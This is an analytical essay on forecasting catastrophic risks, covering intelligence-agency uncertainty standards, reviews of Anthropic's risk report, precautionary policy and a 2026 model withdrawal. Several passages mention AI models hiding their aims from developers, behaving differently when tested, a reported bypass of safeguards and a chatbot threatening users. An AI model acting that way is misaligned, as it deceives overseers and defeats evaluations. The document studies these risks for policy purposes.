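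In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standard set of questions, and in September the Institute began publishing four leading models' forecasts of catastrophic risk. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models gave an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity a median probability of 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts had given 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

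Models can answer thousands of questions a day, so researchers will be able to test them far more thoroughly than any panel of people. But like the superforecasters, the models have earned their reputation on short-range questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists as an open problem how quickly the models' accuracy falls on less conventional questions, starting with conditional ones. The models were probably also trained on a great deal of what people have written about AI risk, including earlier forecasts, so their agreement with the experts is only weak evidence that the experts are right.

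## How intelligence agencies state judgements on unproven threats

A minister who is told that an AI disaster has a 3% chance also needs to know whether the figure comes from good evidence or from guesswork. Intelligence agencies have had to make this clear for decades, because they write about hidden weapons programmes and planned attacks. American agencies now have strict rules for wording such judgements. Congress demanded them after the agencies failed to prevent the September 11 attacks and wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

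### The failures of 2001 and 2002

Before 11 September 2001, nobody had flown a hijacked airliner into a building, so the technique that killed nearly 3,000 people that day had no track record. But Algerian militants who hijacked an Air France jet in 1994 may have planned to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. American agencies also knew that al-Qaeda wanted to attack, and the president's daily brief of 6 August 2001 included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US".

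According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the CIA's counterterrorism centre had not analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, and had no list of signs that someone was preparing to do it. Terrorists learning to fly large jets would have been an obvious entry. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix reported his suspicions about students at flight schools. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had been training on a jumbo jet simulator. These clues are clearer in hindsight than they were that summer, when there were many other threat reports. Analysts would also have needed similar lists for truck bombs, ships and poisons, but a list takes little time to write.

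In October 2002 the agencies made the opposite mistake. They stated in a joint estimate that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) counts 42 paragraphs supporting this view at the start of the estimate, followed by a two-paragraph box of doubts about the nuclear evidence. After the 2003 invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

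The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that analysts had treated missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons. The analysts had some reason to expect deception, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 war that Iraq's secret nuclear programme was much bigger than previously thought. But although concealment could explain why a search found nothing, finding nothing was not evidence that Iraq had weapons.

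Under Bayes' rule, a search that finds nothing should not make an analyst more confident that a country has hidden weapons, however good the analyst assumes the country is at hiding them. Suppose the analyst is 80% sure that the weapons exist and thinks a search would miss them 60% of the time. After a search finds nothing, the analyst should be about 71% sure, since 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71. If the country could hide its weapons perfectly, the figure would stay at 80%. Only positive signs of concealment, such as lorries leaving a site just before the inspectors arrive, could raise it above that.

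The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the Iraq case, argued that if analysts had assessed the same information well, they would still have thought Iraq likely had active weapons programmes, but they would have been much less certain.

### What the American directive requires

A law of 2004 required the agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly, and a directive of 2007 put this into practice. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American agencies. The directive asks analysts to be objective, timely and free of political aims, to draw on all available sources, and to follow nine standards of tradecraft:

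1. Describe the quality of the sources and methods.
2. Express and explain the uncertainty in major judgements.
3. Separate information from assumptions and judgements.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Address what matters to the reader, including the implications.
6. Argue clearly and put the main message first.
7. Explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, or that it has not changed.
8. Make the most accurate judgement possible.
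9. Use charts, maps and other visual material where they help.

The third standard applies to the Iraq estimate. Analysts have to state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and they should explain what follows if it is wrong. If the 2002 estimate had included the sentence "we assume that Iraq is hiding its programmes, and without this assumption the evidence is thin", readers would have known what to question.

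The fourth standard relates more closely to the failure of 2001. Under it, analysts should consider other explanations and possible futures, especially when an unlikely event could do great damage. They should also identify **indicators**, developments that would change their judgement if detected. Choosing these in advance helps because, once something has happened, people can easily convince themselves that it fits what they already believed.

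Under the eighth standard, analysts must not avoid a difficult judgement to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst fails to meet this standard by writing only that there is no evidence of a threat when the reader needs to know how likely the threat is.

### Seven words for likelihood

ICD 203 gives two sets of terms for seven ranges of probability and strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, called the probability yardstick.

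| American terms | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
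| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

British analysts use words because a figure such as 55% would look more precise than most of their evidence allows. Their yardstick of probability terms is also meant to stop them from writing that something "might" happen without saying how likely it is. The yardstick's ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who believes 7% has to round up or down, and no term covers exactly 50%. American and British analysts also use the same words differently. American analysts call a 40% chance "unlikely", while British analysts call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds considerably more worrying.

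Both scales work poorly for rare catastrophes. On the British scale, "remote chance" covers the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for human extinction by AI, the AI experts' 3%, and a chance of one in a billion. The American scale does not go below 1%. For harms this large, the difference between 3% and 0.38% may decide which precautions are worth taking, so an estimate should give the number as well as the word.

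Friedman and Zeckhauser use the term **consequence neglect** for concentrating on how likely each outcome is and paying too little attention to how bad it would be. The opposite mistake is **probability neglect**. Friedman and Zeckhauser criticise a well-known training text for telling analysts to rank hypotheses by credibility and then concentrate on the ones at the top. An analyst who follows that advice could stop considering an attack with a 3% chance, even if it would do more damage than everything else on the list.

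### Likelihood and confidence are separate scales

Likelihood is the judged probability that an event will happen or that a statement is true. Analytic confidence describes how solid the evidence and reasoning behind that probability are. Analysts can therefore assign the same likelihood to two events but have very different confidence in the two estimates.

Suppose one kind of attack has succeeded once in 18 attempts and another has succeeded 199 times in 1,998. Laplace's rule gives 2/20 for the first and 200/2,000 for the second, so both have an estimated 10% chance of success. If each then succeeds once more, the first estimate rises to 3/21, or 14%, while the second stays at about 10%. Someone who has to decide today should treat the two alike, but if the decision can wait a month for more evidence, there is much more to gain from waiting in the first case.

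British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a short statement of where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. For AI, changeability alone can justify low confidence in a judgement about next year's models.

Readers have not always wanted this second scale. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a trial that the US Defense Intelligence Agency began in January 1976. Analysts added a percentage to their judgements for probability and a letter from A to C for how much they trusted their sources. The agency then asked 750 readers for their opinions, and 128 (17%) replied. Most liked the percentages, but there was little enthusiasm for the letters, so that July the agency kept the percentages and dropped the letters.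 Because so few readers replied, the survey is weak evidence of what the rest wanted.

The American agencies later brought back confidence levels without agreeing on what they meant. A paper written in 2019 and released by ODNI (2024) criticizes the 2007 directive for never defining them. Most agencies accepted the labels high, moderate and low. All based the labels mainly on the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Reports that put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence confused senior officials. The 2015 directive banned that combination but still doesn't define the three levels. According to the paper, analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper discusses improving the guidance, rebuilding the system, replacing it or doing nothing, and readers were asked which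 they preferred.

The paper also gives an example of a nonsensical judgement: "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment". An analyst with poor evidence should not be almost certain of an invasion. But the same analyst could reasonably say that Sylvania will almost certainly not invade tomorrow, because countries rarely invade each other on any given day. Weak evidence should leave an estimate close to the base rate, which may be far from 50%. A new threat often has no agreed base rate, so people with equally weak evidence can reach very different estimates.

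### METR's verdict on Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of July. It judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) to be low. Its previous report had said "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Neither phrase is on the American or British scale, and people could use "low" for one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

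Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave the opinion of the evaluator METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises this opinion in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

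The two halves are compatible partly because they are about different things. A catastrophe would require a model that is both misaligned and able to do enormous damage. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is badly misaligned, but only a one in a thousand chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.03%, even though misalignment is far from ruled out. METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. In ICD 203's terms, the judgement depends on the assumption that the models' abilities are limited, which becomes less safe with every new model.

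Tests of what the models can do would be the natural indicator, but some are becoming less useful. According to the blog post, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to register further progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

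Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its reasoning as a chain of claims, which makes its conclusion easier to check than if it were stated alone. It calls severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". Four separate arguments support this, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and tests of how those models behave. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", provided they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that had learned to hide its aims from its developers might undermine at least two of them, because earlier models could have hidden theirs too.

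Some models can tell when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety. But an analyst could easily repeat the mistake made over Iraq by treating good behaviour as a sign of danger, which means deciding in advance that no result could be reassuring.

Jurkovic and colleagues also explain how they worked, as the first of the American standards would require. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led to small changes that did not alter their conclusions. Even so, a reader may want a review by someone who has more access and is not subject to a veto.

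### Do the methods make judgements better?

Rules about wording are little use if the judgements are poor. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes tested the accuracy of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports on the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, which Mandel and Barnes compared with what happened.

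The study measured two kinds of accuracy in the analysts' forecasts. **Discrimination** is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. **Calibration** is how closely the probabilities match actual frequencies. If calibration is perfect, events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. The analysts did very well on both, and their forecasts explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The main error was too much caution. Likely events happened more often than the analysts had forecast, and unlikely ones less often. The analysts were even more cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

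These results are impressive, but nobody outside the unit answered the same questions, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from training or secret information. Some of the questions may have been easy. The forecasts were also about politics and conflict in a region the analysts knew well, whereas a new hacking technique has no such history to learn from.

The way an agency scores forecasts can also encourage analysts to overstate their certainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider an analyst in 2012 who thinks there is a 60% chance that Syria's president will survive the year. If she gets a point for naming the right outcome, she can expect 0.6 points by predicting that he will stay. If she instead gets the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 for an honest forecast and 0.6 for claiming 100%. Under the Brier score, which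 is used in forecasting tournaments, she does better by being honest, because her expected penalty is 0.24 for forecasting 60% and 0.40 for claiming 100%.

The **analysis of competing hypotheses** (ACH), another common tool, has done less well in experiments. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised it to stop analysts from collecting support for their favourite theory. An analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports the others.

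Paul Lehner and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008) by asking 24 people to weigh evidence about an explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. ACH reduced bias towards their first theory only among those with no professional experience of analysis. The 24 people were divided by both method and experience, so each group was tiny, and the difference between novices and professionals could easily be chance.

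In a later experiment, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami asked 50 working intelligence analysts to judge which of four tribes a person belonged to, a problem with a known mathematical answer. About half had just learned ACH and used it, while the others worked as they liked. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. Many analysts in both groups gave probabilities that did not add up to 100%. When the researchers corrected this mathematically and then averaged several analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%.

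One experiment with an artificial problem can't show whether ACH helps with real ones, which seldom come with all the relevant information. But the method has a weakness when used on unproven threats, since missing evidence never counts against a hypothesis that includes concealment. In a table about Iraq, "it has weapons and hides them well" would have had few marks against it, and ACH might have ranked it above "it has no weapons" once a single unreliable informant claimed to have seen some.

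These results support asking several people for separate probabilities and combining them. The standards on assumptions, alternatives and indicators have been tested less. The best argument for them is that they let a reader see where a judgement could go wrong, which is useful even if they don't make the analyst more accurate.

### A British judgement on AI and hacking

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, when nobody had yet reported an intrusion run mostly by an AI agent. The assessment uses the probability yardstick throughout and draws on classified intelligence, published research and industry knowledge.

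Its boldest judgement was that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely" up to 2027, which on the yardstick means a probability of 25–35%. In the next sentence, it states that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". That sounds certain, even though the previous judgement implies roughly a 30% chance that they will not.

People still directed the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported six months later, so it did not contradict the judgement. The break-ins of July 2026 are harder to classify. Nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was about as automated as it could be, but the NCSC was writing about people who use AI as a weapon. It had not defined "fully automated" or "advanced", so critics and defenders could score the forecast differently. Even a clear case of a fully automated, advanced attack would not prove the NCSC wrong,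 because events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

The judgements that are less likely to be wrong are also less informative. Five of the six key judgements describe something as "almost certain", for example that AI will continue to make parts of hacking more effective. Almost any improvement would make that true. The NCSC had also predicted in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. It did not say how large the increase would be, and attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

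The assessment is more useful when it explains how the threat would grow. It predicted that AI would mostly improve existing methods, with the biggest change in finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks would shrink further. The events of 2026 mostly fit this. The assessment also gave a "realistic possibility" (40–50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences fell behind or stayed the same. A reader who expected defences to improve would know that this estimate did not apply.

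The NCSC's published text has no confidence ratings and lists no indicators. It warns that technical surprise is likely, which suggests that the NCSC was not highly confident in every judgement. A company deciding in 2025 whether to replace an old system would have learned how likely the NCSC thought various dangers were, but not which events over the next two years should lead it to replace the system sooner.

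### Rewriting "there is no evidence"

Suppose a briefing says, "There is no evidence that AI-written propaganda is a danger." The sentence could have any of the four meanings set out at the beginning, and it gives no date, place or type of harm. The analyst has to choose a question whose answer can be checked against events, such as whether AI-written propaganda will change the winner of a national election anywhere in the world in 2027.

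The analyst could then make a rough calculation. Suppose 40 countries hold national elections that year, and one in 20 is close enough for propaganda to decide it. That leaves two. If there is a 3% chance in each that AI-written propaganda changes the winner, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.97², or about 6%. All three inputs are guesses, and the 3% is the weakest. A proper estimate might read:

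> AI-written propaganda can change people's beliefs, and some groups already use it. It is very unlikely (about 6%) to change the winner of a national election anywhere in 2027. Confidence in this judgement is low because nobody has measured the technique's effect on votes in a real campaign, and the tools are changing quickly. Experiments show only that it can persuade people who agree to read the text. This estimate depends on propagandists still finding it hard to reach large numbers of undecided voters. If they can do so cheaply through chatbots that people already trust, the probability could be several times higher. The technique is more likely to change the result of a local election, where a few hundred votes can be decisive and few researchers are looking. The probability should rise if a study of real voters finds a shift of more than one percentage point, or if investigators uncover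 a campaign that held long conversations with many thousands of voters. It should fall if researchers with full access to platform data repeatedly find effects too small to decide even a close race.

Changing the weakest guess, the chance in each close election, shows how far to trust the wording. If that chance were 6%, the total would be about 12%, which is still "very unlikely". If it were 1.5%, the total would be 3%, which is "remote". The British scale has no term for the original total of 6%, which falls between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely".

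The estimate will also be hard to score, because an election might be changed without anyone finding out. Its indicators are therefore things that investigators could find, such as a large campaign or a measured shift in votes. If nobody looks for them, the absence of findings in 2027 should hardly lower the probability for 2028.

The new version is longer than the sentence it replaces and easier to dispute. A sceptic can argue that 3% is too high for a close election, and a worried reader can argue that propagandists can already reach voters. An official who runs local elections would also learn that the danger may be greatest in those elections, which the original did not suggest.

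## When to act before there is a record

An official might read that AI-written propaganda has about a 6% chance of changing the winner of a national election next year. Even if that is the best estimate anyone can make, she can't decide whether to act from the probability alone. She also has to consider how bad the harm would be, what a precaution would cost and how much it would achieve. Two officials who judge these differently can accept the same 6%, reason correctly and reach opposite decisions.

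### The price of a precaution

Take a harm that would cost 1,000, in any unit, and a measure that costs 2 and would halve the chance of it. If the chance is p, the measure saves 0.5 × p × 1,000 on average, or 500p. That is more than 2 once p is above 0.4%. For a harm that costs L, and a measure that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk, the measure pays when:

p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose two people agree that the chance of harm is 1%. One expects the measure to halve the risk, so her threshold is 0.4% and she supports it. The other expects it to remove only a tenth of the risk, so his threshold is 2% and he opposes it. New evidence about the chance of harm would end their dispute only if it moved their estimate below 0.4% or above 2%, so they would do better to find out how well the measure works.

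People who disagree about the chance of a threat can also agree on whether to take a measure against it. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. With the figures above, the superforecasters would narrowly reject the measure and the experts would support it. If the measure cost 1 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 0.2% and both groups would support it.

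The formula includes everyone's losses, but a company has little reason to count other people's. A developer that pays the 2 might lose only 10 of the 1,000, while strangers bear the rest. If it counts only its own losses, the measure isn't worth its cost until the chance of harm reaches 40%. A company can therefore be honest about the probability and still take far too few precautions.

### Waiting a year for a study

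Somebody can usually propose a study before a government acts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the threat is real, meaning that it will eventually strike unless someone prevents it. Suppose also that a free one-year study would show for certain whether the threat is real. The table gives the average gain from three plans, compared with doing nothing. The temporary measure costs 0.2 for the year, a tenth as much as the permanent one.

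| Plan | A real threat has a 10% chance of striking during the study | A real threat has a 50% chance of striking during the study |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent measure now | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Study first, act only if the threat is real | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Temporary measure during the study, permanent only if the threat is real | 4.8 | 4.8 |

For the slower threat, waiting for the study is better than taking a permanent measure, because 99 times in 100 the results will show that there is no need to spend the 2. For the faster threat, waiting is worse, because half of the real disasters would happen before the results arrive. The two plans are equally good when a real threat has about a 40% chance of striking within the year.

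The temporary measure does best in both columns, but only if somebody can lift it. A rule may remain after the reason for it has gone because companies have rebuilt their products around it, or because an agency now exists to enforce it. If the measure will in practice be permanent, its gain falls to 3, and waiting is better against the slower threat.

Irreversible harm is a reason to hurry. The table's figures are for threats whose first strike does all the damage. If the first accident caused a loss of 50 instead of 1,000 and taught people how to prevent the rest, waiting a year to act against the slower threat would lead to an average loss of 0.025 instead of 0.5.

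In a 1974 paper about building on wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, because people can't revise it when they learn more. Opponents of hasty laws and opponents of hasty AI releases both rely on this argument, which supports whichever side is trying to stop the less reversible step. A legislature can repeal a bad law, though not without some loss. Extinction is irreversible, but most AI harms are much easier to reverse.

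A study is also worth waiting for only if some result would change the decision. If this one missed a real threat half the time, a reassuring result would lower the chance from 1% to about 0.5%, which is still above the 0.4% threshold. The official would take the measure whatever the study found, so she would gain nothing by waiting for it.

### Precautionary rules

These calculations need a probability, which for a new threat may be little better than a guess. The precautionary principle is an attempt to decide without one. Its weak forms rule out only the bad argument that uncertainty alone justifies delay. For example, the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Almost anyone can accept this, partly because it doesn't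 specify how much evidence is enough, and partly because the word "cost-effective" still allows people to weigh costs against expected benefits.

Strong forms of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. Under the Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners drew up in 1998, people who want to start a risky activity have to make the case for its safety. The strictest versions of the principle forbid the activity until its proponents succeed.

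The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every choice, including doing nothing. A ban on DDT protects birds but may allow more malaria. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. Releasing an AI model that finds software flaws could help criminals, and withholding it could hinder the people who repair those flaws, so the principle forbids both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at one danger at a time. He still accepts a narrower rule that governments should give special weight to avoiding the worst outcome when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability.

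In 2014, Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four colleagues defended a strong rule, but only for ruin, by which they mean harm that spreads across the world and cannot be undone. Their argument depends on repetition. If an activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin each time people do it, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 100 times and 63% after 1,000. Earlier gains cannot make up for ruin, because nothing can be gained after it. Sunstein's objection does not apply to this rule in most cases, since malaria and side effects, however terrible, are not ruin.

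Someone still has to decide which stories about ruin are plausible enough to count, and that requires the kind of probability estimate the rule was supposed to avoid. Taleb and his colleagues applied the rule to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, whose accidents they considered local, and many biologists think they were wrong about the crops. A precaution may also carry its own risk of ruin. For example, a ban on advanced AI could remove one danger but also the means to stop an engineered epidemic.

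In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to make the principle consistent. Each version has three adjustable parts: how bad the possible harm is, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution follows. Steel adds that a precaution is acceptable only if the same version of the principle, with the same standard of evidence, does not also forbid it. He says people should prefer the cheapest acceptable precaution.

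Suppose a government wants to ban an AI model because it could conceivably cause a disaster. A ban could conceivably cause one too, so if a conceivable disaster is enough to rule something out, the precautionary principle also rules out the ban. The government has to raise the standard, perhaps to "supported by an experiment or an incident", until only one of the two dangers meets it. This answers the objection that the principle is incoherent, but it doesn't help when the evidence for both dangers is equally good, and two careful people could still choose different standards.

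### Tiny chances of vast harm

If the harm is large enough, the threshold formula justifies almost any measure. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, and some philosophers also count those who would then never be born. If the total came to 10¹⁶ lives, the formula would justify killing a million people to halve the risk, even if the chance of extinction were only 1 in 5 billion. Philosophers call this problem **Pascal's mugging**. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon gets Pascal's wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Pascal agrees because he multiplies the reward by the probability of receiving it, which he cannot put at zero.

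The best reply is that nobody can estimate a chance of 1 in 5 billion, for the reasons Ord and colleagues gave about flawed arguments. A measure may also have an equally small chance of causing the disaster it is supposed to prevent, in which case the two chances cancel out. Ignoring every chance below one in a million is a simpler rule, but it fails when a larger risk is made up of many small ones. The rule would ignore each of a thousand separate risks of 1 in 2 million, even though they add up to about 1 in 2,000.

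The usual forecasts for AI, even the superforecasters' 0.38%, are within the range that people insure against. But some of these forecasts are unstable. The college graduates put the chance of extinction at 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another, which implies about 160 million expected deaths in the first case and 270 in the second. An official who relied on these answers could justify an enormous programme or almost none.

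### Should policy wait for evidence?

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that require a large commitment. They also called for more research on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Supporters of this approach have since asked governments to produce evidence as well as wait for it. They want governments to encourage tests before release, make companies publish their safety practices, track harms after release and protect outsiders who test the models.

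Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that high standards of proof have often served to delay action. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper's claim that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. They present these alongside a 2024 letter against the California bill and ask the reader to guess which is which.

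Although the quotations sound alike, a demand for proof can be reasonable about one subject and dishonest about another. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry's allies were asking for evidence that existed. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause mass deaths. The tobacco case shows that people can misuse the demand for proof, but it doesn't show how often they do.

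Casper and colleagues' better argument is that waiting doesn't by itself produce evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the chatbot but, they say, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and AI companies pay for much of the research that would reveal them.

Casper and colleagues separate **substantive regulation**, which limits what AI developers can do with their systems, from **process regulation**, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring packets to list their contents is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. They draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because governments learn more through them. They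 list 15 aims for process regulation, including registers of powerful models, risk assessments by outsiders, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully met nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

They call the risk of needless paperwork practically negligible. That is fair for a register but less so for an outside risk assessment, which takes skilled people weeks. A report also prevents harm only if somebody reads it and acts. If a threat could strike before the reports came in, process rules alone would have the same weakness as the plan to study first.

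In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor call the idea of a probability for the risk from artificial general intelligence "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favor resilience, which means helping society absorb harm and recover, over trying to keep dangerous AI out of people's hands. Faster software repairs and better checks on synthetic DNA orders are useful whoever the attacker is, and whether or not the attacker uses AI.

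The threshold formula shows that resilience can be worth paying for when it reduces several risks at once. Suppose three separate dangers each have a 0.2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. A measure that costs 2 and halves only one of these risks saves 1 on average, so it loses money. If it halves all three, it saves 3 on average. But humanity cannot recover from extinction, so resilience can reduce that risk only by stopping a smaller disaster from growing into it.

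The camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan was one of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 article, and the camps all want more testing, more disclosure and better records of harm. They still disagree about whether to restrict what developers may build or release while the evidence is thin. The answer depends on how soon the harm might come and whether anyone could undo it.

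### Promises that wait for a test result

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. An **if-then commitment** specifies an ability, a test for it, and what the developer will do if a model passes. Leading AI companies have published such commitments since 2023. For example, a company might promise to add stronger filters and better protection against theft before releasing any model that gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. Sceptics can accept this because they expect the safeguards never to be required, while worried people get the safeguards when they are needed, provided that the test works.

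A model close to a safety threshold can pass or fail a test by chance. A company might promise to hold back a model if at least 20% of novices using it complete a set of laboratory tasks, and test each model with 77 people, the size of the AI group in Active Site's trial. A model with a true completion rate of 25% would score below the threshold about 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% would reach it about 11% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models but also hold back more harmless ones.

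Laboratory trials are also slow, and quicker tests can stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the maximum. Some models behave differently when they are being tested, and tests don't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

A line can also lose its meaning once a model crosses it. For example, after AI matched the virologists on their test, a later panel of forecasters put the risk of an epidemic no higher than before. The panel may have been right, but a company with a product to sell has a strong motive to reach the same conclusion about any line its model crosses. In a voluntary scheme, the company also decides whether the result counts and can rewrite its promise. Outside testers and legally binding rules would reduce this problem, though a poor test is harder to correct once it is written into law.

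### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order included Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

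The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. The letter cited a broader fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could employ the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign body with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat.

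Anthropic objected that the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers already had. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models the company tested, including some from rivals, could find the same software flaws. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. The dispute is about r, the share of the risk that the order removed. If other models were just as useful to an attacker, r was close to zero, and even a very high chance of attack would not have justified the order. The order could have been worth a great deal if the bypass gave attackers abilities that only Fable 5 had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that r was close to zero, and the government published no tests to support a higher value.

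The decision was quick. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat, though an official said the two sides had talked for hours that morning (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). One export-control expert said the department had never used this power before, and others doubted that the power covers models that people use over the internet. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the government had assessed the risk itself.

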